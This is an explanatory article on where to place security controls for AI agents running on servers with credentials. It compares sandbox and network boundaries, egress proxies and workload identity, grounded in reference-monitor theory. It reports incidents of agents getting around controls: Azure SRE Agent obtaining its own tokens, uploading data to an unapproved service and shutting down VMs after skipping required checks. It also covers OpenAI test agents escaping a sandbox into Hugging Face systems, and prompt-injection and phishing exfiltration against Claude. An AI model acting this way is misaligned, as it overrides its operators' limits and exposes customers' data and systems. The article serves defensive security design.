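# Security controls for AI agents on servers with credentials: at the perimeter, on the workload, in the agent's process and in the kernel

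## What changes when an agent runs on a server with credentials

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that the model can take actions as well as write text. It acts through tools, which are functions that search a mailbox, read a file, run a command or call another company's service. Many agents began as coding assistants on developers' own machines. Companies now also run agents on servers, where an agent may hold keys to production systems, reach internal networks and work with nobody watching.

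Azure SRE Agent is a Microsoft product that investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. Microsoft reports more than 1,300 deployments across its own services and says they have mitigated 35,000 incidents. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused to give its Claude models enough access to take down an internal service, and that it now grants such access routinely.

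Security engineers disagree about where to put the checks on an agent that runs on a server with credentials. They can isolate the machine it runs on, tie its permissions to a verified identity, inspect each action inside the agent's own software, or have the operating system refuse forbidden operations. Each option acts at a different point between the model's output and its effect on the world, so comparing them requires knowing how the output leads to the effect.

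### From the model's output to its effect

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that call tools repeatedly on a person's behalf. In its example, a user asks for a text file summarizing what recent emails say about an event. The model calls a tool to search the mailbox, makes further calls to retrieve messages, and then makes a call to write the file.

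The model produces only text. The harness, the software around it, calls the model in a loop, offers it tools, fetches credentials and carries out its requests. Suppose an agent on a server has corrected a configuration file and needs to push the change to a GitHub repository. The harness gives the model its standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, the conversation so far and the results of earlier calls. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. In this case the tool runs shell commands, and the arguments are `git push` and the name of a branch. Before running anything, the harness may check the request against a set of rules. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, permission rules determine whether a call runs, is blocked or waits for a person's approval, as Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* explains. If the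 call passes, the harness starts `git` as a new process.

The harness then mostly waits while `git` runs. `git` calls the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files and a network connection. It finds a credential, perhaps in a file or an environment variable, and attaches it to a request. The request leaves the server, in some deployments through an egress proxy that all outgoing traffic must go through and that can refuse or rewrite it. GitHub checks the credential and updates the repository. The harness adds the reply to the model's text, and the loop repeats.

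A push is an easy case because one call has one effect. But agents also write and run programs, and a single call that starts a script can lead to hundreds of file operations and connections that never appear as tool calls. Many harnesses also reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common protocol for connecting to tool servers. When such a server is remote, the action takes place on a machine whose kernel the agent's operator may not control. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the line between decision and action as blurry in agents. They argue that a rule about individual clicks and keystrokes stops working as soon as the agent takes another route, and that a rule about intentions may have nothing concrete to apply to.

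### A developer's machine and a server

On a laptop, the agent runs under its user's login. Claude Code works with the user's files, command line and network connection, so by default it can read much of what the user can read, often including keys. Anthropic lists ten kinds of credential file that people should exclude or clean before giving an agent even read-only access to a code directory.

A laptop's protection is mainly the person using it, who knows what the task was and can stop the agent. Claude Code at first asked for approval before every write, shell command and network connection, but Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of the prompts and paid less attention the more of them they saw. Experienced users approve automatically about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. People seem to be bad at checking single steps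 and somewhat better at noticing that the task as a whole has gone wrong, although Anthropic expects even that to get harder as agents write longer commands and work in groups.

Running an agent on a server removes most of this supervision and gives the agent more authority. Azure SRE Agent can start on a schedule or in response to an incident, and Microsoft says customers connect it to code repositories, databases and MCP servers, among other things. Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) announced the general release of a feature that lets the agent reach resources on a customer's private network. Microsoft's *azure sre agent* news page describes an agent with its own identity in Entra, the company's directory of accounts, so it no longer has to use an employee's identity. One agent may also serve a whole team whose members have different permissions, from read-only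 access to the ability to change anything. A person can still approve the agent's actions, and Microsoft requires this for every change the agent makes to production systems. But an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one incident, and the person who approves the last one has probably not followed the others.

Some security controls are easier to apply on a server. A laptop holds its owner's accumulated files and logins, so erasing it after each task is impractical. A server environment can start empty and be deleted when the work ends. For example, Claude runs code for claude.ai users in a container (an isolated environment for programs) whose files last for one session and which has no access to the user's own machine. Operators can put such containers on a network with no direct route to the internet, give the agent's account only the permissions it needs, and log all traffic at one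 proxy. They also know exactly which program they started, and where. The platform can certify those facts to other services, a procedure called attestation, and those services can then accept the program's verified identity in place of a stored password. On a laptop, dozens of programs run under the same person's login, so a remote service has trouble telling the agent from its user.

A server therefore provides a better basis for technical controls and also needs them more. Anthropic says that preparing to run code on its own servers was mostly traditional security work, such as configuring networks and isolating customers from one another.

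### Four failures of Azure SRE Agent

In August 2026 Microsoft described four occasions when Azure SRE Agent, though not under attack, did something its engineers had not wanted. In the product's original design, the harness, tools, credentials and code written by the agent all shared one machine, a layout Microsoft traces to coding assistants.

In an early test of a feature for proposing code changes, the agent's short-lived GitHub token expired. Only the harness was supposed to obtain credentials, but the agent prompted a researcher to complete a login and saved the resulting tokens on its own disk for reuse. The agent and the harness shared a filesystem with no barrier between them, so the agent could read the code that handled its logins and do that job itself.

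In another case, an alert contained a screenshot, and the agent had no tool for reading images. It found a free public text-recognition service online and sent the image there. This was a test image, so no customer was harmed, but a customer's screenshot could have ended up in a stranger's logs the same way. The agent's instructions prohibited the transfer, but no network control blocked outgoing traffic to unapproved destinations.

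The third failure involved a secret left in a customer's code repository. The agent found it during an investigation, quoted it in its findings and stored it in its long-term memory with a note never to use it. The note did not protect the secret, because it was now in a report and a memory store that no procedure for replacing leaked credentials covered. The agent had used its access as intended, but the system had no filter to remove secrets from tool results before they reached the model.

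The last case did affect a running system. Microsoft had instructed the agent to deallocate virtual machines (shut them down and release their resources) only after five safety checks. In one run, the logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent matched the situation to a remembered case in which deallocation had been safe, and went ahead. Both its credential and the operation were valid. Nothing outside the model made the shutdown depend on completed checks, and the approval policy did not cover the path the agent took.

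Microsoft chose these stories to explain a redesign that moved the controls out of the agent's reach. It gives no failure rate and cites no independent investigation, so the stories can't show how often agents go wrong. They are still useful for comparing controls, because each would have required a control to catch something different. A filter on outgoing traffic would have stopped the image, but not the shutdown of the virtual machine, which the agent carried out over a connection it needed for its ordinary work. The memorised secret involved no forbidden destination, program or login.

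### Three sources of harm

Anthropic groups the risks of agents by source. A user may misuse the agent, maliciously or carelessly, for instance by telling it to bypass a check the user finds annoying. The model may take a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen its own models escape a sandbox, a restricted environment, to finish a task, and it warns that more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but find more unexpected ways around restrictions. An outsider may attack through ordinary software flaws or through prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material the agent reads steer it as if they came from its user.

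All four of Microsoft's failures originated in the model. The command that shut down the virtual machine came from a misapplied memory, but a resentful employee's request or a sentence that an attacker planted in a log file could have produced the same command. In each case, the harness would receive the same tool name and arguments, and the cloud service would receive the same request under the same credential. Microsoft says there is no difference between invented and injected commands once they reach execution.

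The origins can be hard to separate even before that point. In February 2026, in an internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine work. The prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. This could be filed under any of the three headings, because the researcher playing the attacker wrote the instruction, a legitimate user submitted it, and the model did what its user had apparently requested.

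*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, other companies and several universities, proposes a defence that treats the model as an untrusted component and aims to block prohibited actions whatever their cause. The defender then does not have to infer the intention behind a command, which the command itself does not reveal. However, when a justified shutdown and an unjustified one use identical commands, a rule based only on the command must permit both or forbid both.

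### The reference monitor and the confused deputy

Programs with valid access and bad instructions were a problem long before language models. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) addressed it for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The usual defence at that time was a barrier around the machine and all its users, which worked against outsiders. But Anderson's "malicious user" already had legitimate access and could write programs, so he concluded that the defence had to be in whatever controlled the execution of those programs.

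His answer was the reference monitor. Every time a program refers to data, to a device or to another program, the monitor compares the reference with a list of what that program or its user may do. One can picture the list as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and entries such as "read" or "execute". Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements the idea:

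- The system must always invoke it. If some programs can skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same requirements.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that its subject can alter offers no protection.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise they have no grounds for believing that it works in every case.

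Anderson applied the test to a Honeywell computer of the period. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the supervisor program, which handled input and output for users, ran mostly with that confinement switched off. So the system did not always invoke the check. The supervisor could not itself count as the check, because it and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. The same trade-off applies to agents, whose harnesses and proxies are also substantial programs.

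*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states the first of these requirements as a general principle called complete mediation, under which the system must check every access to every object for authority. The principle also applies during startup, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted designs that remember the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. The deallocation of the virtual machine clearly breached complete mediation, since the agent had a path to production that the approval policy did not intercept. It also breached their principle of fail-safe defaults, under which a system denies access unless it has a positive reason to permit it, so the system should have refused the shutdown when two safety checks were missing.

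Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege holds that every program and every user should have only the privileges necessary for the job. They recommended it chiefly because it limits the damage from accident or error, so it suits a component that errs as unpredictably as a language model. It is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software, whose job the developer fixes in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of the request "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". The agent should have access only to that issue and be able to write only in its comment box, but nobody could have specified those privileges before the user typed the request. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the right privileges change, and by then the agent may have read text from strangers.

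Least privilege also leaves a gap, which *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates with a nearly true story from a company that rented out computer time. The company's compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. It could also write debugging output to any file its user named. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it even though the user had no authority over that file.

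Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the company and the user, with no way to indicate which it was using when it opened a file. Removing permissions would not have helped, because each was needed for a legitimate purpose. His remedy was the capability, an object that designates a particular file and carries the permission to use it. When a user hands a program a file this way, the program works with only that user's authority.

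A shared agent on a server is in the same position as the compiler. It holds powerful credentials because its administrators need them, but it also takes requests from people with much less authority. Microsoft warns that if all users share one agent identity and one memory, a low-ranking user could use permissions they don't have through the agent, or teach it something that changes its behaviour when an administrator uses it later. Prompt injection is a more extreme version of this problem, because the person who wrote the planted text may not even have an account on the system.

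### Where the check runs and what the policy refers to

Anderson's definition does not specify where the monitor must be. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows it to consist of several enforcement points, such as an egress proxy and a tool gateway, provided that together they check every security-relevant action before it takes effect and the agent cannot bypass them. The four positions in the current debate differ in where the check runs and what its policy refers to.

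| Position | Where the check runs | What the policy refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox and network boundary | Outside the agent's environment, in the software that isolates it and in the egress proxy | The files present in the environment and the network destinations open to it |
| Workload-bound policy | Where a service issues a credential or receives a request | The verified identity of the program, task or caller |
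| In-process enforcement | Inside the harness, just before a tool call runs | The name of the tool and the arguments of the call |
| Kernel-level mediation | In the operating-system kernel beneath the agent's processes | Operations such as opening a file, starting a program or making a connection |

The wording of a policy depends on where it is enforced. For the `git push` from earlier, a rule at the network boundary might allow this machine to connect to GitHub. A rule bound to an identity might allow this task to write to this one repository. A check in the harness can refuse a push to the main branch because the branch name is in the arguments. Branches don't exist at the kernel level, but the kernel can let `git` read a key file and refuse the same file to a script the agent just wrote. People express a policy in different terms from those available where a machine can enforce it. *Agent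 Security is a Systems Problem* calls this mismatch the semantic gap.

Products combine these positions. An egress proxy that adds a credential to each approved request controls both the destination and the identity, and Microsoft's redesign combines isolation with credentials kept outside the agent's environment. The disagreement is over which check should still work when the others have failed.

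## The case for controls at the sandbox and network boundary

A boundary around an agent's environment limits what any program inside it can reach, whatever led the program to try. If the environment has no route to an address, a request to that address fails. Engineers need to know what the task requires so they can block access to everything else, but they don't need to predict the agent's behaviour or interpret its reasoning.

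Anthropic recommends setting limits at the sandbox and network boundary first and steering the model second, because training, instructions and classifiers (smaller models that look for suspicious content) make a bad action less likely but can't rule it out. On a prompt-injection benchmark from the company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time in a single attempt, and about 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. An agent that reads log entries and support tickets all day gives outsiders many attempts. If an attack needs a network route that doesn't exist, it fails no matter how many times the attacker tries.

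The tools for building boundaries are also older than AI agents. An agent opens files, starts processes and makes connections like any other program, and for years attackers have been testing the software that restricts those operations. Anthropic says the standard components have been dependable across its products, and that the faults were in the parts it wrote itself.

A firm boundary can also give the agent more freedom. Claude Code's sandbox on users' machines lets the agent read files, confines writing to the project's directory and denies network access by default. Permission prompts fell by 84% after Anthropic introduced the sandbox, because the agent could do most of its work inside it without asking. Needing fewer prompts matters more on a server, where there may be nobody to answer them.

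### What the environment shares with its host

The first part of the boundary separates the agent's programs from the host they run on. The common methods differ mainly in how much of the host the programs can still access.

A container gives a group of processes its own view of the files, the network and other processes, but those processes still share the host's kernel with everything else on the machine. A flaw in that kernel could let code escape the container. Operators can reduce this risk by removing administrative privileges, making the container's own files read-only and blocking system calls (requests to the kernel) that the work doesn't need. Docker, the most widely used container software, blocks about 44 system calls by default. Anthropic says a container's strength depends on its setup.

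gVisor, the software that Anthropic uses for code execution on claude.ai, puts another program between the container and the kernel. It intercepts system calls and handles most of them itself. The host's kernel is still underneath, but malicious code has to break gVisor first, and even then it has only limited access to the real kernel.

A microVM has its own kernel, and processor features isolate it from the host. It shares the physical hardware, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and the code that imitates devices such as disks and network cards. Firecracker, a widely used microVM program, leaves out most of those imitated devices to give attackers less to target. Anthropic rates correctly configured gVisor and virtual machines equally highly, and warns that a virtual machine isn't automatically safer than gVisor because its security depends on the hypervisor and the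 device code.

That warning was borne out in October 2026. ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* describes a contest that August in which Vercel, a cloud hosting company that runs customers' agents in Firecracker microVMs, invited researchers to attack its sandboxes. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reports that Vercel's chief executive later confirmed that a researcher in the contest had found a previously unknown flaw in KVM, the part of Linux that Firecracker relies on. The researcher says he went from inside a virtual machine to full control of the host. Vercel had not published the affected versions or a patch at the time of the report, so outsiders couldn't judge how widely the flaw applied or how hard it was to use.

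The boundary also determines which files exist inside the environment. An operator can copy in only the directories the task needs and make them read-only. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine that sees only the folders its user selects. Cowork offers read-only access, full access, and a mode that allows writing but not deletion. But a file inside a permitted folder can be a link to a file outside it, so the software has to follow the link before it checks the path.

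### One route out, closed by default

A microVM isolates an agent's program from the host, but that alone doesn't stop the program from sending everything it can read over the network. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, says that isolation without control of outgoing traffic "contains the process, not its consequences", and describes how Vercel handles this problem.

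The usual design removes every network route except one, which leads to an egress proxy outside the environment. On a single machine, the operator can start a container with no network and connect it to the proxy through a socket, a local channel between programs. A microVM can use a similar channel to its host. In the cloud, the operator puts the agent on a private network without an internet gateway and sets the firewall to block all outgoing traffic except to the proxy.

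Removing the other routes matters because programs usually get the proxy's address from a setting, and some ignore that setting. Anthropic's example is a standard networking function in Node.js, a common environment for running JavaScript, which ignores it by default. A program that ignores the setting will bypass the proxy if another route exists; otherwise, its connection will fail. Vercel avoids the problem by having Linux on the host redirect every outgoing TCP connection and name lookup through a firewall, so the program doesn't need the setting.

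In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, a software vendor, describes a public scheme that scores this difference on a 4-point scale. A control that a program can ignore gets 1 point, while a design that keeps the protected resource out of the sandbox, such as a sandbox with no network device, gets 4. Two products that both advertise a "sandbox" can therefore score 1 and 4, although most of the scheme's product scores were inferred from documentation rather than tests.

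The proxy should refuse any request that no rule allows, following Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. However, according to Vercel's documentation, a new sandbox has unrestricted access to the public internet until the customer chooses a stricter policy. Customers can tighten the policy while the sandbox is running, so they could let an agent download software packages during setup, then block the package registry before the agent runs any code of its own.

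Name lookups need the same controls as connections. Before a program connects to a site, it sends a DNS server a request to translate the site's name into a numerical address. That request leaves the environment and can carry data. The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) reports that the security company BeyondTrust found this gap in Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, a service that runs agents' code. Its sandbox mode was supposed to block network access but still permitted name lookups, which let code inside exchange data with an outsider. Amazon called this intended behaviour. It told customers who need complete isolation to run the service in a private network instead, and recommended a firewall for name lookups. Vercel's strictest policy blocks all traffic, including lookups, and its firewall otherwise filters lookups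 by the same list of names as connections.

An allowlist may contain domain names, address ranges or both. Names suit public services, whose addresses change and often serve many unrelated sites. Ranges suit private networks, where an operator might allow one internal service and block all the addresses around it.

### What the proxy can read

Most traffic uses TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, so a proxy that only forwards it can't read the requests. The proxy can still see the IP address and the hostname, which the program sends unencrypted when it opens the connection. That is enough to allow GitHub and refuse an unknown text-recognition service. However, the program supplies the hostname, and Anthropic warns that code in its sandbox runtime could give an approved one and reach a different site.

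To read encrypted requests, the proxy has to terminate TLS, holding one encrypted connection with the program and another with the destination. The operator has to install a certificate in the environment so that programs trust the proxy as if it were the destination.

| What a rule may need to know | Proxy passes TLS through | Proxy terminates TLS |
|---|---|---|
| The destination | Yes, but from a name that the program supplies | Yes, and the proxy opens the onward connection itself |
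| The repository or other path | No | Yes |
| Whether the request reads or writes | No | Usually, from the method and path |
| Whose credential the request carries | No | Yes |
| Whether the content is confidential | No | Only if a filter can recognise it |

If the proxy terminates TLS, it can allow the `git push` from the previous section to one repository and refuse pushes to the rest. Otherwise, it can only allow or refuse all traffic to GitHub. The branch name is in the request body, in git's own format, so the proxy must also parse that format to protect the main branch.

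An operator can choose which traffic to decrypt. Vercel terminates TLS only for domains where the customer's policy requires it, using a certificate authority that it creates for each sandbox and discards afterwards. For those domains, the policy can set rules based on a request's path, method and headers, and can have the firewall add a credential. Customers can also forward selected requests to their own proxy, for example to remove sensitive fields or scan downloaded packages. Tuttle writes for Vercel, which sells this product, and his article describes the design but doesn't measure how well it works.

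### The harness outside, the agent's code inside

Anyone building such an environment has to decide whether to put the harness inside it. Anthropic's deployment guide puts all of Claude Code, including the harness, inside the boundary. Microsoft split Azure SRE Agent, keeping the harness and the model's reasoning loop in what it calls a trusted runtime and running model-written code and tools in a separate microVM for each agent. A narrow interface connects the two parts.

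Inside its microVM, the agent can examine files, start processes and install packages freely. It can't touch the software that sets up its environment, supplies its tools, applies policy or fetches credentials, because none of that software is on the same filesystem. The boundary blocks outgoing traffic by default, and the model can't change that rule. Microsoft chose microVMs over containers because containers share the host's kernel, and it didn't want arbitrary code from a model running against that kernel. It also needed environments that start quickly enough for interactive use.

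Anthropic arrived at a similar layout in Claude Cowork for a different reason. The first version ran the whole agent in a virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent loop outside the virtual machine and kept code execution inside. It judged that this barely affected security, since the virtual machine still controlled which files and network the agent's code could access.

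The division means that the boundary covers only what runs inside it. Anthropic also moved Cowork's local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some of them need to work with databases and other programs on the host. It now treats them like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which ones to allow. An action through one of those servers never crosses the virtual machine's boundary, so the boundary can't stop it.

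### A harmful instruction from a legitimate user

Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026 is the clearest evidence for favouring sandbox and network boundaries over defences that act on the model. An employee received an ordinary-looking email containing a prompt that got Claude to send out a file of cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

Anthropic attributes the result to the source of the instruction. Its defences in the model are designed to detect text that tries to divert the agent from what its user wants. Here the user had supplied the text, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. It concluded that only the environment could have prevented this, with a file boundary that kept the credentials out of reach and a network boundary that blocked the request whatever its purpose.

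The 24 out of 25 result shows how reliably one successful prompt worked. It doesn't estimate how often phishing an agent's user succeeds, which depends on the wording and on whether the user is fooled. Anthropic doesn't report repeating the exercise with the two boundaries in place, so its conclusion rests on how they work, not on a test. The reasoning is convincing for an unapproved address, but "only" is slightly too strong. The exercise defeated the model's judgment, and a fixed rule in the harness against reading that file doesn't depend on that judgment either.

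When the researchers discussed the working prompt on Slack, a colleague pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack. They added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the instructions. It would be difficult to keep hostile text away from agents in a company where so many of them read so much, but controls at the sandbox and network boundary don't depend on doing so.

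### Data that leaves through an approved address

The exercise used an outside address that an allowlist would have blocked. The main objection to the position is that an attacker may not need such an address. Agents have to reach some services to do their work, and most of those services can also store or publish data. An allowlist limits which services an agent can reach, but not what it does there. Microsoft found allowlists insufficient because a thief would often send a stolen credential to services the agent needs, such as GitHub, Azure and package registries.

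Anthropic ran into the problem in Claude Cowork, which has to call Anthropic's API to work. An outside party reported that a malicious file in a user's folder could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to Anthropic under the attacker's key. The egress proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's API was on its list of permitted destinations. The virtual machine and the proxy both worked as designed, but the files still reached the attacker's account.

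Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as permission to use every function the agent can reach at that site. It had previously treated an entry as a judgment that the site was safe to talk to, but allowing its own API had meant allowing uploads to any Anthropic account. To fix this, it added a second proxy that reads the traffic to that API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere.

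This is a good solution for Anthropic's own API, because Anthropic issues the tokens and knows every function behind the address. An operator whose agent uses GitHub, a cloud provider and several databases has to work out how each service's requests show whose account they affect, and update the rules as the services change. Anthropic also put the new proxy, which is part of the boundary, inside the virtual machine that the boundary is supposed to contain, because on its servers a request from Cowork looks the same as one from any other customer.

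Under this reply, a list of allowed destinations, the simplest version of the position, is no longer enough. The proxy must also check whose authority a request carries, and that check can fail too. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports that Docker fixed a flaw in November 2026 that let the proxy in its agent sandboxes release credentials to destinations the user had not approved, even though the microVM isolation held.

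### When the approved service is the weak point

A service on an allowlist can also have flaws. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off, escaped their sandbox through an internal service for software packages and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The package service could reach the internet, so the agents could too once they controlled it. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) concludes that if a workload can take over a destination on its allowlist, it can also reach everything that destination can.

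The chief executive of Coder argues that the incident exposed a badly built sandbox and reveals little about sandboxes in general. OpenAI's account partly supports him. The company's outbound controls blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, and the agents got out only through the shared service, which many workloads had been accessing with the same credential. But the agents also exploited previously unknown flaws, which better configuration does not remove. The chief executive concedes that the public disclosures he relied on contained little about how the machine and its files were isolated, so his evidence does not justify his confidence that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome.

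The incident doesn't show how often models would escape from ordinary deployments either, because these models were unusually capable at hacking, the test rewarded persistence, and the protections in OpenAI's products were absent. It does show that a boundary with a single shared exit is too weak for such models. Most of OpenAI's fixes add controls at the boundary. The company now requires high-risk code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, puts two independent layers of network control around them, and isolates, restricts or replaces the services that remain reachable. It has also expanded its monitoring of the models' reasoning and actions, so it isn't relying on the boundary alone.

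In October, Smalley (2026) reported in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the security company AIR had found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, whose design Tuttle had already described. The flaw could let an agent leak data through an approved server. AIR knew of no real attack that used it and said that Vercel did not yet know how to fix it. The finding shows that a firewall outside the agent's reach, even with a strict allowlist, can let data out if an approved server passes it on. The reported leak did not involve breaking out of the microVM, and because it depended on an approved server, it gives no reason to think that data would escape from a sandbox with all outgoing traffic blocked.

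An agent that has to repair cloud systems or update code usually needs some network access. Its operator can still keep the list of allowed destinations short, prefer services that can't reach the internet themselves, and put a second network control behind the first. Each measure reduces the number of routes an agent could find, but the remaining routes may still be unsafe.

### Which of the Azure failures it stops

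Of Microsoft's four failures, a network boundary would have completely stopped only the screenshot upload, because the text-recognition service would not have been on the list of allowed destinations.

Controls at the boundary would only partly have prevented the GitHub login. Moving the harness out of the agent's environment would have hidden the login code that the agent copied, but a capable model could probably write its own, and the agent needed to reach GitHub for its work. A proxy that terminates TLS could have blocked GitHub's login addresses while leaving the repository accessible, but only if somebody had thought to write that rule. Microsoft attributes the full fix to issuing and renewing credentials outside the microVM.

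The other two failures, the memorised secret and the virtual machine shutdown, would have happened anyway. The agent was supposed to read the repository that held the secret, and it needs access to Azure to manage systems there. Even a proxy that inspected the whole shutdown request would have found nothing about the two safety checks the agent had skipped.

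## The case for binding policy and credentials to the workload

A firewall that lets a server reach a database lets every program on that server reach it. The harness may need the database while a script the agent just wrote does not, but both connect from the same address. An address also doesn't identify a workload for long, because cloud platforms constantly delete containers and give their addresses to new ones. In the incident at OpenAI, many workloads used the same credential for the shared package service, so the credential didn't show which workload had sent a request.

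The alternative is to attach authority to the workload, meaning a running program with a particular job. The program proves its identity, receives permission for one task on behalf of a known caller, and loses that permission when the task ends. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues for this instead of the common practice of running an agent under a service account. Developers typically put a service account's long-lived password in a configuration file, give the account standing permissions and never review them. This is risky for ordinary software and riskier for an agent, which chooses its actions based on material its developer never saw and can pass work to other agents.

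*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes replacing the agent's standing permissions with a token that lists the person it acts for, the task, the tools and kinds of action allowed, the permitted network destinations, a budget and an expiry time. Someone who copied the token could use it, at most, to carry out the rest of that task.

### How a program proves what it is

A program could prove its identity with a password, but then something has to deliver the password and protect it on the machine. SPIFFE, an open standard that predates AI agents, avoids this by having the platform confirm the program's identity. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) explains how SPIRE, the standard's reference implementation, does this.

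In SPIRE, a central server signs all the identities. Each host runs a helper program, which SPIRE calls an agent, though it is not an AI agent. The helper first proves to the server which host it is on, for example with a document the cloud provider issued for that machine or with a security chip.

When a program on the host needs an identity, it calls the helper through a local interface, the Workload API, which by design requires no password. The helper queries the operating system, the container software and Kubernetes (a widely used system for running containers across many machines) to find out which process is calling and how it was started. If the results match an entry the operator registered, the program receives a signed identity document.

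The SPIFFE identity document contains a name such as `corp/agents/procurement` and may be valid for only a few minutes. It is either a certificate like those websites use or a JSON Web Token, a short piece of signed text. With certificates, both the client and the server in a TLS connection can prove their identity, whereas on the public web usually only the server does. *AIP* (2026), which proposes its own protocol for agents, lists Uber, Stripe and Netflix among the companies that use SPIFFE in production.

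SPIFFE identifies the caller, but the receiving service or a separate policy engine still has to decide what that caller may do. SPIFFE can also distinguish callers only by the facts the helper checks. If the harness and model-written code share a container and the operator registered only facts about the container, that code can obtain the harness's identity. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on Kubernetes, therefore gives every agent and every class of tool server its own account. It also turns off automatic delivery of Kubernetes tokens to containers that run model-written code.

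The identity also stays the same when the agent's behaviour changes. After the model has read an attacker's instructions, the harness is still the program that the operator registered, and its identity document is still valid.

### Naming the person as well as the agent

A workload identity doesn't show who gave the agent its task. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, says an agent that sorts support tickets works for the business, so it should act under its own identity, with permission to read the queue and change only routing and labels. An agent that changes infrastructure usually does so for a particular engineer, so he would have each request carry both identities and let the agent do only what both it and the engineer are allowed to do.

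Thakker rules out lending the agent the engineer's login. The agent would have access to everything the engineer can reach, and the logs wouldn't show which of them had acted.

OAuth, the standard that lets people give one application access to their account on another, already supports tokens that name two parties. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes a design in which a gateway in front of the tools exchanges the user's token for a narrower one, with the user in the `sub` field and the agent in the `act` field. Operators can also limit a token to one service and a short lifetime. A deployment service that receives such a token can check the engineer's and the agent's permissions separately and record both names.

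### Unfinished standards for agents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a project on agent identity with a concept paper in February 2026. The paper received about 650 emailed responses, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Most respondents preferred adapting existing standards to inventing new ones. In the same article, Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said that standards are normally much more mature when NIST begins this kind of work.

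In August NIST warned in a blog post that shared logins, static tokens and overly broad access would bring back weaknesses that identity specialists had spent decades trying to remove (Biometric Update, *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI*). In October *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten design principles (summarised in Biometric Update, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*). Under these, every agent should have an identity separate from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should be unable to alter the log of its actions. NIST accepts that current standards and products don't fully meet all ten principles, and plans to publish a practice guide with working examples from its laboratory.

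The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is at an earlier stage. *AIP* describes four drafts on agent identity from early 2026. One draft combined SPIFFE, OAuth and WIMSE (an IETF effort to make workload identities work across different systems), but the draft's authorisation section read "TODO Security". Another tied an agent's credential to its owner's identity, which works for two parties but not for a chain of agents that pass a task along.

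By autumn the IETF's OAuth group was holding a series of meetings partly about agents. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, cautions that discussing a proposal doesn't make it a standard. Agents came up again at the IETF's 127th meeting, in San Francisco, where the OAuth and WIMSE groups met alongside a separate session on tracing what agents do with delegated authority (Flanagan, 2026, *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*).

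Companies can already build much of this from existing parts. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that Block, a payments company, runs SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth together in production. This is good evidence that a company can operate the combination, but it doesn't show how many attacks or mistakes it stops.

### Network rules for a process instead of an address

The same idea can apply to network connections. Segmentation divides an internal network so that a program can reach only the systems it needs. Operators have traditionally written segmentation rules based on addresses, but some products instead identify the process that opened a connection. They can let the approved database client connect on a port and refuse another program on the same machine.

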